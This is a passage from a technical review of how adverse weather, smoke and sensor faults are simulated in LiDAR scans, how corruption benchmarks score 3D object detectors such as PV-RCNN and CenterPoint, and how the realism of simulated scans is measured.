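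Even so, two of the three rain simulators that Kilic and colleagues applied to KITTI made PV-RCNN much worse at detecting cars. Its AP on cars of medium difficulty dropped from 79 to 56 with their own simulator and to 18 with an older rain model by Goodin and colleagues. It hardly changed with a fog model by Bijelic and colleagues that had been adapted to rain. A claim that a detector is robust to simulated rain therefore means little unless it names the simulator. Kilic and colleagues attribute most of the missed cars to deleted points. Some of that loss may come from the threshold rather than the rain, because rain of this kind removes so little light.

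### Snow, one beam at a time

Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2022), in *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection*, place all the flakes individually and model the full echo that comes back along each beam. Their program has four steps:

1. For each of the sensor's lasers, it scatters flakes at random over a flat disc around the vehicle. The snowfall rate, typically up to 2.5 mm/h, determines how many there are. Their diameters follow a distribution from meteorology, and no two flakes may overlap.
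2. For each recorded point, it finds the flakes inside the beam and calculates the share of the beam that each one blocks, allowing for flakes that hide behind others. The rest of the beam reaches the object.
3. It calculates an echo for every flake and for the object.
4. It adds the echoes together and keeps the highest peak as the new point.

The height of each echo is proportional to

ρ · f · ξ(R) / R²,

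where f is the share of the beam that the flake or object intercepts. Suppose a flake 5 m away has a reflectivity of 0.9 and covers 1 per cent of the beam, and the other 99 per cent reaches a car at 50 m with a reflectivity of 0.1. If the receiver sees the whole beam at both distances, the echoes are

flake: 0.9 × 0.01 / 5² = 0.00036

car: 0.1 × 0.99 / 50² = 0.00004.

The flake's echo is about nine times as strong as the car's, so the program moves the point from the car to a spot 5 m in front of the sensor. The flake's echo is stronger because the flake is ten times closer, which makes its echo a hundred times stronger for the same amount of reflected light. If the same car were closer than about 17 m, its echo would be the stronger one and the point would stay on the car. At 50 m, a white car as reflective as the flake would return an echo roughly as strong as the flake's.

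The result also depends on the sensor's optics. In many LiDARs the laser and the receiver sit side by side, so very close to the sensor the receiver cannot detect light from the area that the laser lights up. The overlap factor ξ is zero up to a distance R₁, rises linearly to 1 at a distance R₂, and stays there. If ξ were below about 0.11 at 5 m, the flake's echo would be weaker than the car's and the point would stay on the car. This won't happen with the sensors in question, since Hahner and colleagues state in their fog paper that the overlap is complete within 2 m. The factor matters for flakes closer than that, where the 1/R² term would otherwise make every flake's echo very strong and the program would fill the scan with false points.

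This program adds echoes together, which changes the result when two objects are close. Each echo is spread over about 3 m of range, so the echo of a snowflake 1 m in front of a car merges with the car's echo and can shift the peak. The rain program can't reproduce this merging because it compares single drops and assumes an infinitely short pulse.

The two programs also calculate differently how much light a flake blocks. The flat-disc model divides the flake's width by the beam's width, so a flake 1.5 mm across blocks 10 per cent of the beam at 5 m. In the round beam used by Kilic and colleagues, the same flake blocks 1 per cent. The flat model exaggerates the echo of an individual flake, although the total effect also depends on how many flakes each program puts into the beam.

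Flake size is also uncertain because meteorologists measure snowflakes by the diameter of the drop they melt into. *DenoiseCP-Net* (2025), which simulates rain and snow by ray tracing, multiplies this diameter by a factor from 1 for wet, compact snow to 5 for dry, feathery flakes. At a factor of 5, a flake covers 25 times the area of its melted drop, so two simulations with the same snowfall rate can produce very different amounts of clutter.

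In Hahner and colleagues' snowfall program, a pulse that misses every flake loses no strength. Kilic and colleagues instead weaken every echo according to its distance, in both snow and rain. Hahner and colleagues consider their approach more realistic, and it fits the physics of large, separate flakes better. It would be less suitable for fine blowing snow, which behaves more like fog.

### The wet road underneath

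Snowfall usually comes with a wet road, and water on the road removes points even when no snowflake is in the beam. A dry, rough road scatters light in all directions, including back to the sensor. A film of water acts partly as a mirror and reflects much of the pulse away from the car. For a sensor 1.7 m above the road, water reflects between a quarter and a half of the light at 10 m, depending on polarisation, and between 63 and 77 per cent at 30 m, where the beam hits the road at a much shallower angle. In the STF recordings, Hahner and colleagues found that wetness was the main cause of missing road points.

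Their wet-ground program first fits a plane to the road. From each road point's return strength, range and angle, it works out the reflectivity ρ₀ of the dry surface. It then follows the light into the water, down to the asphalt and back out. Some light bounces several times between the asphalt and the underside of the water's surface, and adding up all these bounces gives

T = T_in · ρ₀ · T_out / (1 − ρ₀ · R_w),

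where T_in and T_out are the shares of light that pass through the surface on the way in and out, and R_w is the share that the surface reflects back down. The program mixes this wet value with the dry one according to how far the water fills the road's texture, which it assumes to be 1.2 mm deep. With 0.53 mm of water, the depth in one of the real recordings, the wet value gets a weight of 44 per cent. Finally, the program deletes the point if its new strength is below the sensor's noise level, which it estimates from the scan itself.

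The published program treats every point within half a metre of the fitted plane as road. This would include the wheels and lower bodywork of nearby cars, so the program may remove some points from the objects the detector has to find.

The four programs treat a beam as follows:

| Program | Weakens every echo with distance | Creates false points | Deletes points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, Hahner and colleagues | Yes | Yes, from a continuous fog echo | No |
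| Fog, Kilic and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rain and snow, Kilic and colleagues | Yes | Yes, from the strongest single particle | Yes |
| Snow, Hahner and colleagues | No, only where flakes block the beam | Yes, from the sum of all echoes | Only on wet ground |

### Learning the return strength from real weather

Formulas are better at predicting where points disappear than how strong the surviving ones are. Return strength depends on the paint, the angle, the water on each surface and the sensor's own processing, and manufacturers keep much of that processing secret. *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* (Anand, Lohani and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a two-step system, PICWGAN, which moves and deletes points with the rain and snow program by Kilic and colleagues, then assigns new return strengths with a neural network.

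The network trains on 5,000 simulated scans and 5,000 real ones for each kind of weather, with the real snow scans taken from CADC and the real rain scans from Boreas. This stage doesn't need bounding boxes, which Boreas lacks for its rainy drives. The simulated and real scans show different streets, so there is no correct answer for a particular point to train on. Instead, the network trains against a second network that learns to distinguish its output from real scans. Another pair of networks translates in the opposite direction, and the round trip has to restore the original strengths, which discourages the system from producing a different scene.

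These two conditions alone would still allow values that look right overall but are wrong for a given surface. PICWGAN therefore also penalises any departure from a physical estimate,

I = ρ · cos θ · exp(−2aR) / R,

where θ is the angle at which the beam meets the surface. The reflectivity ρ comes from a NASA library of materials, with asphalt for roads and wood for trees. The estimate is crude. It gives every car the same material, for example, and uses the rain formula with a fixed rate of 30 mm/h for both rain and snow. It also falls with R and not with R², unlike the formula in the snowfall program. Its purpose is only to keep the network within plausible limits while the real scans supply the detail.

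*ReaLiTy and LADS* (Anand, Lohani and colleagues, 2026) extends the method so that one system can imitate a different sensor, different weather or both. The team has released snowy and rainy versions of scans from SemanticKITTI (a version of KITTI with a label for every point), nuScenes and the simulated dataset VoxelScape. Each altered scan keeps the file name and format of its original, so developers can reuse the existing labels after removing the boxes of objects that the simulated weather has erased.

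In both systems the learned part changes only the return strength, so the network cannot correct the mistake if the physical program puts too many snowflakes near the sensor or deletes a dark car that the real sensor would have seen.

### Smoke, exhaust and dust

Smoke, unlike fog, has a source, a shape and an edge, so a single attenuation coefficient for the whole scene cannot describe a plume that hides half a car. In *Physically-Based LiDAR Smoke Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection*, Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2026) simulate the plume as a moving fluid in Unity, a video game engine. They calculate the smoke's density, temperature and velocity on a 3D grid from the equations of fluid flow. The simulation makes hot smoke rise and adds a force to preserve the small swirls that a coarse grid would smooth away.

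The program then turns the smoke into small spheres and casts the LiDAR's rays at them. It keeps only a random 17 per cent of the hits, because real smoke lets many pulses through. It then adds noise to the ranges of those hits. In a recorded street scan, it places the smoke against a car, at the front or rear, along one side, along two sides or at a corner. It converts the smoke points and the scan's points to a grid of beam directions and keeps the nearest point in each cell, so a smoke point replaces the car's point behind it and cells without smoke points don't change.

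This gives believable partial occlusion, but it is less detailed than the snowfall program because it doesn't model how real smoke weakens a pulse that passes through it and hits the car. The merging step only keeps either the smoke or the car.

In *A New Adversarial Perspective for LiDAR-Based 3D Object Detection*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on recordings of real smoke and water mist to generate clouds of both without fluid equations. A survey table in *WILD SAM* (2026) also lists a simulator for exhaust gas, which condenses into visible clouds in cold weather.

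Dust has received less attention than rain, fog, snow or smoke. Kilic and colleagues mention dust as a strong scatterer, and their program could in principle simulate it, since the program accepts any distribution of particle sizes. But the program spreads particles evenly through the air and, as they acknowledge, misses uneven clouds. The dust behind a truck on a gravel road is uneven, so the method for smoke would be a better starting point, with heavier particles and a source that moves with the wheels.

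### Generating whole scans

The programs described so far need separate equations for each kind of weather. *WeatherGen* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a single trained network to produce snow, fog and rain. The network is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from data step by step and can then turn pure noise into a plausible scan.

Such a model needs many examples of bad weather, which are scarce. Wu and colleagues make most of them with a simple operator that takes a clear scan, thins out the points according to their distance and the severity of the weather, and adds random noise. It also applies a correction learned during training. A separate component compares the model's output with real bad-weather scans and pushes the two towards the same statistical distribution. A few real scans are enough because the model uses them only to adjust its output, not to learn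 what a street looks like.

*OmniLiDAR* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers more conditions with one model, including sensors with fewer beams and scans from drones and walking robots. The user selects one of eight fixed categories with a short text such as "a driving scene with falling snow and low visibility". The text cannot describe the scene in any more detail. All the weather in the training data comes from physical simulation, so the model can combine simulated snow with new streets but cannot learn anything about snow that the simulator left out.

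Generated scans are also harder to use for the tests in the previous section. A tester who applies an operator to a seed scan still has the original scan and its boxes. A scan generated from noise has no original or boxes, so the tester has to get it labelled or rely on another detector's labels, and has no detector output from an original scan to compare against in a metamorphic relation.

### Effects that the simulators leave out

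*Snow on surfaces.* The snow programs add flakes to the air but put no snow on the cars. Yang and Bos criticise simulators for this, because settled snow changes the shape and reflectivity of the objects that the detector has to find. *SnowyLane* (2025) includes snow on the ground. It builds entire rural roads in the driving simulator CARLA, with three levels of snow cover, tyre tracks and banks left by snowploughs. However, it is for lane detection and does not add snow to recorded scans. PICWGAN may learn some of the change in brightness from its real snowy scans, but it can't raise the height of a roof to represent 10 cm of snow on top.

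On a wet motorway, tyres can throw up a dense cloud of spray behind each vehicle, which none of the rain programs above includes. Some specialised simulators do model spray. According to Zheng and colleagues, Shih and colleagues (2022) scanned real spray repeatedly to reconstruct it in 3D and generate new point clouds from the reconstruction, and Scheuble and colleagues (2024) combined fluid dynamics with a sensor model. Yang and colleagues (2024) added splashes and spray to rain in CARLA. PICWGAN and ReaLiTy take their geometry from Kilic and colleagues, so they have no spray either.

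Dirt, ice or a water drop on the sensor's cover blocks or weakens laser beams in the same directions in every scan while it stays in place. The weather programs described here simulate particles only in the open air and treat the sensor as clean.

In the worked example above, a sensor that reports both the strongest and the last echo would return the flake at 5 m and the car at 50 m. A simulator that keeps only the strongest echo would delete the car point. Recording the last echo doesn't eliminate false points, since Hahner and colleagues still found many among the last returns in real fog. The snowfall program already calculates the full echo, so it could output a second peak with little extra work. This would be harder for newer learned systems such as OmniLiDAR, which stores a single return for each beam direction.

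*Processing inside the sensor.* The sensor used for KITTI and STF adjusts its gain by a method its manufacturer has not published, and always spreads return strengths over the full scale from 0 to 255. The fog program imitates this by stretching the weakened values back to the full scale, which undoes some of the dimming it calculated. The snowfall program removes the sensor's known correction for distance before its calculations and restores it afterwards. PICWGAN learns from values the sensor has already processed, which is probably the best available solution for return strength. But if the sensor's software also filters out isolated points as likely noise, a simulator without that filter will give the detector snowflake points that the real sensor would have removed.

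## How are sensor faults simulated, and which perturbations do most damage?

A scan can go wrong inside the sensor, or afterwards, when the car's software corrects the points for the car's own movement or combines them with a camera image. Simulating these faults takes much less physics than simulating weather such as snow, which changes the light on its way to and from the sensor. Most faults are simulated with a few lines of code that move, delete or add points, and the hard part is deciding how many points to change and by how much.

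### Noisy, missing and stray points

*Range jitter* imitates errors in timing the echo, which become larger with strong sunlight, vibration or a poor sensor. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors*, leave each point's direction unchanged and add a random error e to its range:

r′ = r + e.

In the Gaussian version, the typical size of e ranges from 4 cm at the mildest setting to 12 cm at the most severe. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) instead adds noise to the coordinates x, y and z. This also pushes points sideways out of their beams, which a timing error can't do. At 30 m, neighbouring beams land about 8.9 cm apart, so a sideways shift of 10 cm moves a point past the next beam.

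Points can go missing in several patterns. Li and colleagues imitate random signal loss by deleting between 1 and 33 per cent of all points at random. They imitate a patch that returns no echo, such as a puddle, by picking random points and deleting the 100 nearest neighbours of each. In *Robo3D*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023) delete every point from a few randomly chosen lasers to imitate dust or insects stuck to the sensor. This fits a sensor whose window turns with its lasers, because a speck stays in front of the same laser. On a sensor with a fixed cover, the speck would block one direction instead.

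Two more operators delete points. One imitates a sensor with fewer lasers, and *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (2026) does this by keeping only every k-th row of the scan. The other, which Kong and colleagues call incomplete echo, deletes a share of the points on vehicles to simulate dark paint, which reflects too little light.

*Crosstalk* occurs when a LiDAR picks up pulses from another car's LiDAR. The usual simulation gives a small share of the points a large random offset. The benchmarks by Dong and colleagues move 0.4 to 2 per cent of the points, typically by about 3 m along each axis. In a real sensor, a stray pulse produces a wrong range along the receiving beam, so changing only the range r would be more realistic here too.

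### Motion and misalignment

A spinning LiDAR needs a tenth of a second for a full turn at 10 Hz, and a car at 15 m/s travels 1.5 m in that time. Its software therefore moves all the points into a common frame, using a record of the car's position and heading. This step is called motion compensation. It turns each point p with a rotation matrix R and shifts it by a vector t:

p′ = Rp + t.

Dong and colleagues simulate errors in this step by adding Gaussian noise to R and t, between 0.02 and 0.10 for the entries of R and at most 1 cm for t. The displacement caused by an error in R grows with distance. At 30 m, a point can shift by about 0.6 m at the mildest setting and 3 m at the most severe, so nearly all the damage comes from the rotation.

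Kong and colleagues simulate motion blur from a bumpy road by adding an independent Gaussian offset to each coordinate of each point. Dong and colleagues use the same operation to simulate Gaussian noise. Real motion distortion moves neighbouring points together, so a detector that handles independent offsets may still fail when motion bends a car's outline.

Other road users also move during the scan. KITTI-C, one of the test sets by Dong and colleagues, simulates this by cutting each labelled box into three parts, leaving one in place, and shifting the other two by c/2 and c, where c is between 20 and 60 cm. These shifts are large. A 4 m car seen from the side at 10 m covers about 23 degrees, which a 10 Hz sensor sweeps in 6 milliseconds. At 15 m/s, the car moves only 9 cm in that time. The smear can be larger at closer range or if a detector stacks several successive scans.

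Misalignment with a camera affects only fusion detectors, which combine LiDAR points with images. These detectors need a calibration matrix to match points to pixels. Vibration can make the matrix inaccurate, and Dong and colleagues mention that the sensors used for the ONCE dataset needed recalibration almost every day. They simulate spatial misalignment by adding noise to the matrix, and temporal misalignment by freezing one sensor's data while the other's continues to update, as if the frozen sensor's new data were late.

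### Building a corruption benchmark

The method for simulating sensor faults comes from ImageNet-C, a benchmark for image classifiers. Researchers apply every perturbation to every scan in the validation split of a standard dataset, at several severities, and then test detectors trained only on the original training scans. Li and colleagues applied 25 perturbations to 7,481 KITTI scans. They count 1,122,150 examples, including five severities and an unaltered level for each perturbation.

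| Benchmark | Seed scans | Perturbations | Severities | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | KITTI | 25 | 5 | 8 detectors |
| Dong and colleagues | KITTI, nuScenes, Waymo Open | 27, for LiDAR and camera | 5 | 24 detectors |
| Kong and colleagues | KITTI, SemanticKITTI, nuScenes, Waymo Open | 8 | 3 | 34, including 7 basic detectors |

Most of the models that Kong and colleagues tested are for segmentation, which assigns a class to every point instead of drawing boxes. Both they and Dong and colleagues named their altered versions KITTI-C and nuScenes-C, although the contents differ. A score on "KITTI-C" is therefore ambiguous unless the author says whose version it is. (Below, both names mean the versions by Dong and colleagues.)

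Some operators work only on certain datasets. Dong and colleagues left three of their operators, including motion compensation, out of KITTI-C because KITTI labels only objects in front of the car and does not supply a position and time for each scan. Scoring also differs between datasets. According to *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2024), nuScenes-C uses AP averaged over ten classes and the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which also accounts for errors in each box's position, size and heading.

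These test sets are several years old but still in use. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) compares fusion detectors on all 27 perturbations from Dong and colleagues, and *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* (2026) uses the eight from Kong and colleagues.

### One fault and three scores

The benchmarks summarise robustness in different ways, and the choice of measure can reverse a comparison between detectors. When Li and colleagues applied Gaussian range jitter to KITTI, car AP averaged over five severities fell from 86.77 to 73.75 for PV-RCNN and from 82.14 to 71.97 for CenterPoint. PV-RCNN had the higher AP under jitter but lost more of its original AP.

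Li and colleagues use the absolute loss:

PV-RCNN: 86.77 − 73.75 = 13.02 AP points

CenterPoint: 82.14 − 71.97 = 10.17 AP points.

Dong and colleagues divide the loss by the original AP:

PV-RCNN: 13.02 / 86.77 = 15.0 per cent

CenterPoint: 10.17 / 82.14 = 12.4 per cent.

CenterPoint is more robust by both measures. The main score of Kong and colleagues instead divides a detector's remaining error by that of CenterPoint, their reference detector:

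(100 − 73.75) / (100 − 71.97) = 26.25 / 28.03 = 0.94.

A value below 1 is better than the reference, so PV-RCNN now comes out ahead. It lost more, but it had started higher and still detected cars better in the noisy scans. The remaining AP is the most useful of these figures for a developer choosing a detector, while the loss is more useful for measuring how much harm a fault does. Confusingly, Li and colleagues and Kong and colleagues both call their average "mean corruption error".

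This difference also explains why two studies seem to disagree about whether more accurate detectors are more robust. Dong and colleagues, who measured the AP that remained, found that robustness rises with accuracy on clean scans. Li and colleagues, who measured the AP lost, found that more accurate detectors tend to be less robust.

### Which perturbations cost most

The table gives the AP points lost under nine of the 25 perturbations that Li and colleagues tested, averaged over eight detectors for cars and four for pedestrians.

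| Perturbation | Cars, mildest | Cars, most severe | Cars, average | Pedestrians, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 26.9 | 67.5 | 45.6 | 2.6 |
| Shear (slanting each object) | 4.0 | 77.7 | 39.7 | 16.9 |
| Rain | 27.1 | 27.1 | 26.5 | 2.4 |
| Clusters deleted from objects | 6.0 | 23.6 | 15.5 | 20.3 |
| Gaussian range jitter | 1.7 | 19.7 | 9.7 | 37.0 |
| Clusters deleted anywhere | 1.9 | 7.2 | 4.1 | 7.4 |
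| Rows of the scan deleted | 0.4 | 5.9 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Fog | 0.1 | 4.9 | 1.9 | 6.3 |
| Random points deleted | 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

Range jitter is a moderate problem for cars but the worst of all 25 perturbations for pedestrians. An error of 10 cm matters much more on a body half a metre wide than on a car 4 m long. Many benchmarks report results only for cars, so a developer who relied on one would set the wrong priorities for protecting pedestrians.

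The pattern of missing points matters more than their number. Deleting 20 per cent of the points at random lowered AP on cars by 0.9 points, while deleting at most 17 per cent in clusters lowered it by 7.2, probably because a cluster can remove a whole side of a car while random deletion only thins out the points. Some losses from clusters are unavoidable, however, because the object-level operator deletes up to five groups of 20 points from each object. Even its mildest setting can delete every point on a pedestrian at 60 m, who has only about 11.

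The figures for rain and shear need more caution. Simulated rain reduced detection accuracy about as much at 5 mm/h as at 500 mm/h, which is unrealistic. Li and colleagues trace this to points with a recorded return strength of zero, which make up 59 per cent of the points on KITTI cars but only 10 per cent of those on pedestrians. Kilic and colleagues' rain program deletes these points however light the rain, as its threshold formula implies. nuScenes-C uses the same program at rates up to 7.3 mm/h, and PointPillars lost less than 0.1 NDS points on it. On KITTI-C, at the same rates, PointPillars lost 33 AP points on the easiest cars.

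Shear has a different problem, because Li and colleagues adjust the labels when they scale, turn or move an object but describe no such adjustment for shear. Under shear, the share of predicted boxes that overlapped a car too little to count rose from 10 to 24 per cent, while the share that touched no labelled object stayed at 46 per cent. The detectors apparently still found the slanted cars but drew boxes that didn't match the original labels. How much of the mismatch is detector error depends on what the correct box for a slanted car would be. The same caution applies to free-form deformation, which bends objects out of shape and lowered AP for cars by 34.9 points on average.

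Motion errors did the most damage on nuScenes-C. Dong and colleagues list this among their main findings and note that earlier benchmarks had not tested such errors. Faulty motion compensation cut CenterPoint's NDS from 67.3 to 27.7, compared with 65.8 under crosstalk and 66.8 with up to 30 per cent of the points missing. But the simulated error can move distant points by metres, so the result reflects a serious failure of the car's positioning rather than ordinary driving.

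### Which detectors hold up

Average losses differ little between designs. In tests by Li and colleagues, CenterPoint lost the least, 10.1 AP points on average, and BtcDet lost the most, 12.2, though both use voxels. Detectors that predict boxes in one step lost slightly less than those that refine their initial boxes in a second step (10.7 against 11.2), perhaps because poor initial boxes make the refinement worse.

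The designs differ much more clearly on individual faults. Crosstalk on KITTI-C cut the AP of 3DSSD, a point-based detector, from 91 to 44 on the easiest cars, while the voxel detector SECOND lost less than one AP point. This is probably because 3DSSD processes only a sample of the points and picks many that lie far from the others, which favours stray points. In a voxel detector, most stray points end up in cells of their own.

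Gaussian noise on the coordinates lowered SECOND's AP by 17 points and PointPillars' by only 1.5. PointPillars normally uses wider cells than SECOND and does not divide them by height, so a point that moves a few centimetres usually stays in the same cell. Chandorkar and colleagues also found that voxel detectors are more vulnerable than pillar detectors to shifted points. In their tests, the newer detectors PillarNeSt and FocalFormer3D were as vulnerable to attack as older ones, even though they score 66.9 and 70.5 on clean nuScenes scans, compared with 35.9 for PointPillars. Those attacks were deliberate perturbations, and natural faults could give a different result.

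In tests by Dong and colleagues, fusion detectors generally resisted perturbations better than LiDAR-only ones, but they depend on correct calibration. With a misaligned camera, the fusion detector EPNet fell from 80 to 34 AP on the hardest KITTI cars. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) reports tests with damaged LiDAR and camera data in which some current fusion systems still relied more on LiDAR than on cameras.

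That paper trains its detectors on clean data for the main comparison because some recent detectors had been trained on the same perturbations used to test them. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) also trains its own method on the six perturbations it uses for testing, at the same severity. The method's scores therefore measure performance on faults it was trained on, unlike the scores of a detector trained only on clean scans.

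### Errors within the sensor's specification

The faults above are mostly large enough for an engineer to notice. Pham and colleagues built SORBET, a framework to test what happens when the sensor works normally. They took the perturbation sizes from manuals and published measurements where they could, and tested five detectors on KITTI, including the one from version 5.5 of Baidu's Apollo.

The mildest operator deletes one point in 10,000 from the labelled objects. This removes at most two points from a scan, yet it changed whether Apollo detected an object in 245 cases, or 2.5 per cent of its detections. It also moved 12.5 per cent of Apollo's boxes by more than 10 cm. The output of PointPillars, Voxel R-CNN and TED did not change. Pham and colleagues explain that Apollo adds up the confidence of all points in a region and discards the region if the total is too low, so losing one point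 can push an object below the limit.

Part of the effect may come from the detectors themselves, since some give slightly different results when they process the same scan twice. For PointRCNN, repeated runs differed by four to seven objects, a large part of the 17 that changed when points were missing. Pham and colleagues give no such figure for Apollo, but between 12.5 and 16 per cent of its boxes moved under each of the small perturbations. Such similar shares would be expected if much of the movement came from Apollo itself. Running it repeatedly on unaltered scans would show whether it did.

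Larger changes affected every detector. Removing 60 per cent of each object's points to imitate dark paint changed 20 per cent of Apollo's detections and 10 per cent of detections from TED, the newest of the five detectors. TED has an advantage in this comparison because it detects only cars, which have more points than pedestrians.

To test trajectory predictors, Pham and colleagues measured how far Apollo's boxes moved and added offsets of the same size to the predictors' input. One predictor, Trajectron++, mostly passed a constant offset through unchanged, so a car that appeared 5 cm too far left in every scan was also forecast 5 cm too far left. An offset in only one scan out of three was worse. In the most affected 1 per cent of cases, the error at the end of the forecast reached 2.5 times the offset, probably because a jump between scans looks like a change of speed.

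Losing an object for a single scan did far more harm than a small offset. When the program reused the object's previous position, the forecast was off by an average of 1.8 m along one axis and 1.0 m along the other. For comparison, a car in the middle of its lane has only about a metre between its side and the lane line.

The results for Apollo's own forecasting program are harder to interpret. In a simulated scene with a car in the next lane, the average error along the road was 11 m with offsets of 6 cm and 2 cm along the two axes. With offsets of 34 cm and 58 cm, the error was only 1.2 m. If the offsets were the main cause, larger ones should do more harm, so the simulator's unstable timing may have contributed.

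### A ladder of perturbations

Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari (2025), in *Hi-ALPS*, rank perturbations by how robust a detector has to be to withstand them. They assume that the outer points of an object matter most because they define its outline. Level 0 is the unaltered scan, and the next five levels increasingly target the outline:

1. Move random points a short way in random directions.
2. Move random points towards the centre of the object.
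3. Move the outermost points towards the centre.
4. Add or delete points at random places on the object.
5. Add or delete points at the edges of the object.

A sixth level, which they did not test, is for attacks tailored to a particular detector. They ran six established detectors, including PointPillars and PV-RCNN, on KITTI. With half of each object's points changed, every detector's AP fell from level to level. It was close to the original at level 1, about 75 per cent of it at level 2, and less than half at level 5. People could still recognise the objects. They found no clear link between a detector's design and its robustness. Edge points can also be lost without an attacker, for instance when a passing leaf hides half a car.

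The ranking did not hold when only a quarter of the points were changed. AP then fell with each level up to level 3, but several detectors did better at level 4 or 5 than at the level before. The ranking therefore holds for one proportion of changed points, but not in general.

The levels also differ in how far a point can move. At level 1, it can move by at most 1 per cent of the box's diagonal, which is about 5 cm for a typical car. At level 2, it can move as far as the centre of the box, so a point at a corner could move more than 2 m. The large drop between these levels may come from the greater distance as much as from the change of direction.

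### Matching severities and weighting faults

Every ranking of perturbations depends on where the designer sets the severity levels, because nothing makes "level 3" of snow equivalent to "level 3" of range jitter. Li and colleagues simulated snowfall at 0.5, 1.5, 5, 15 and 50 mm/h, whereas Hahner and colleagues rarely go above 2.5 mm/h in their own snow simulation. If only Li and colleagues' two lowest rates counted, the average loss for cars in snow would be 28.9 AP points instead of 45.6, and snow would drop from first place to below shear.

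Testers could match perturbations by the share of points they change, as in the comparison of random and clustered deletion above. This works for similar faults, but not for faults as different as a missing laser and a bad calibration matrix. It would be better to compare faults at strengths that are equally rare in service, for example the strength of each fault that a car exceeds once in 1,000 hours of driving. This would require fault records from many vehicles.

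Kong and colleagues partly correct for unequal severities by dividing each detector's error by CenterPoint's error under the same perturbation. If snow severely degrades every detector, the ratio stays near 1 and snow does not dominate the average. But the result depends on CenterPoint's strengths, and a fault that CenterPoint handles unusually well will make the other detectors look fragile.

Settings and severities do not explain every difference between benchmarks. Li and colleagues used the same fog program as the KITTI-C team and tested up to a higher density, yet their pedestrian detectors lost only 6 AP points on average, while SECOND fell from 51 to 3 on KITTI-C. This gap probably comes from how each team implemented the program or prepared the scans, so a single benchmark score is weak evidence about fog.

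An average over perturbations also depends on how many of each kind are included. Nine of the 25 operators used by Li and colleagues add noise and three simulate weather, so noise accounts for 36 per cent of the average's weight and weather for 12 per cent. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* gives each scan one of six perturbations and calculates a single AP for the whole mixture, rather than one for each perturbation. But AP depends on ranking all boxes together by confidence, so confident false alarms in one kind of damaged scan can lower the score for the others.

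For a vehicle in service, each fault's weight in the average should reflect how often it occurs. In tests by Li and colleagues, SECOND and VoTr-SSD, another voxel detector, have almost identical average losses of 10.39 and 10.42 AP points. But VoTr-SSD scores higher than SECOND with range jitter (76.2 AP against 71.5) and far lower in snow (26.9 against 48.8). If these were the only two conditions and their AP scores were weighted by frequency, VoTr-SSD would be the better choice only where jitter was at least 4.7 times as common as snow.

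## How can one tell whether a simulated scan resembles a real one?

A failure on a simulated scan matters only if a real sensor would record something similar. Researchers judge the resemblance by looking at the scans, measuring the statistical distance between sets of simulated and real scans, comparing the errors a detector makes on each set, or recording the same roads in clear and bad weather. A simulator can pass one of these checks and fail another.

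### Judging scans by eye

Zyrianov, Zhu and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Generate Realistic LiDAR Point Clouds*, asked people to judge LiDARGen, a network that generates whole street scans from noise. Five students, given real scans for reference, looked at 600 pairs of scan images from different generators and chose the more realistic image in each pair. They preferred LiDARGen to each of three rivals in more than 96 per cent of cases.

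People can miss flaws in a simulated scan. In the same test on nuScenes, four judges preferred LiDARGen in 89 per cent of cases, but it did worse than two of its rivals on a measure of where the points lie on the ground. It put too many points close to the vehicle and too few far away, which would leave a detector with too few points on distant cars.

*CNN-based synthesis of realistic high-resolution LiDAR data* (2019) found that laypeople could not reliably judge point clouds, so it asked 30 LiDAR experts to rate nine versions of each scan from one to five. One of the nine was the real scan, and its rating shows how high a perfect simulation would score. But even experts see only a rendered picture, and they would not notice if points had moved by 2 cm. Shifts of that size were enough to change the output of the detectors that Pham and colleagues tested.

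### Measuring the distance between two sets of scans

Zyrianov and colleagues also introduced a numerical score, the Fréchet range distance (FRD). To calculate it, a program turns every scan into a range image (a grid of distances, one per beam direction) and feeds it to a trained segmentation network, usually RangeNet++. The program ignores the classes that the network assigns and keeps the network's internal features. It then summarises the features of the real scans by their mean μᵣ and covariance matrix Σᵣ, and those of the generated scans by μ_g and Σ_g. *U4D* (2025) gives the formula as

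FRD = ‖μ_g − μᵣ‖² + Tr(Σ_g + Σᵣ − 2(Σ_g Σᵣ)^½),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower value means a closer match.

With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the feature has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in real scans, and a mean of 2.3 and a standard deviation of 0.3 in generated ones, the distance is 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13.

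The distance formula compares only means and covariances. Suppose a feature equals 1 in half of the real scans, which have light snow, and 3 in the other half, which have heavy snow. A simulator whose values form a bell curve around 2 with the same spread would get a perfect score of zero, even though no real scan has a value near 2. The formula also compares whole sets of scans, so it can't identify which individual scans are unrealistic.

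A bigger problem is that the score depends on the network that supplies the features. In *R3DPA*, Sereyjol-Garros, Kirby and colleagues (2026) found that a version of the distance gave unrealistically good scores to scans with corrupted geometry. They traced this to the feature network, RangeNet++, which had been trained on range images twice as wide as the ones being scored and failed to segment the narrower images. They replaced it with a network trained on images of the right size.

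The ranking of two generators, R2Flow and R2DM, depended on how the scans were represented. On range images, R2Flow scored 3.9 and R2DM 9.8, where lower is better. When Sereyjol-Garros and colleagues calculated a similar distance from the 3D points, R2Flow scored 18.5 and R2DM 11.0. They consider the 3D version more reliable because it involves no projection.

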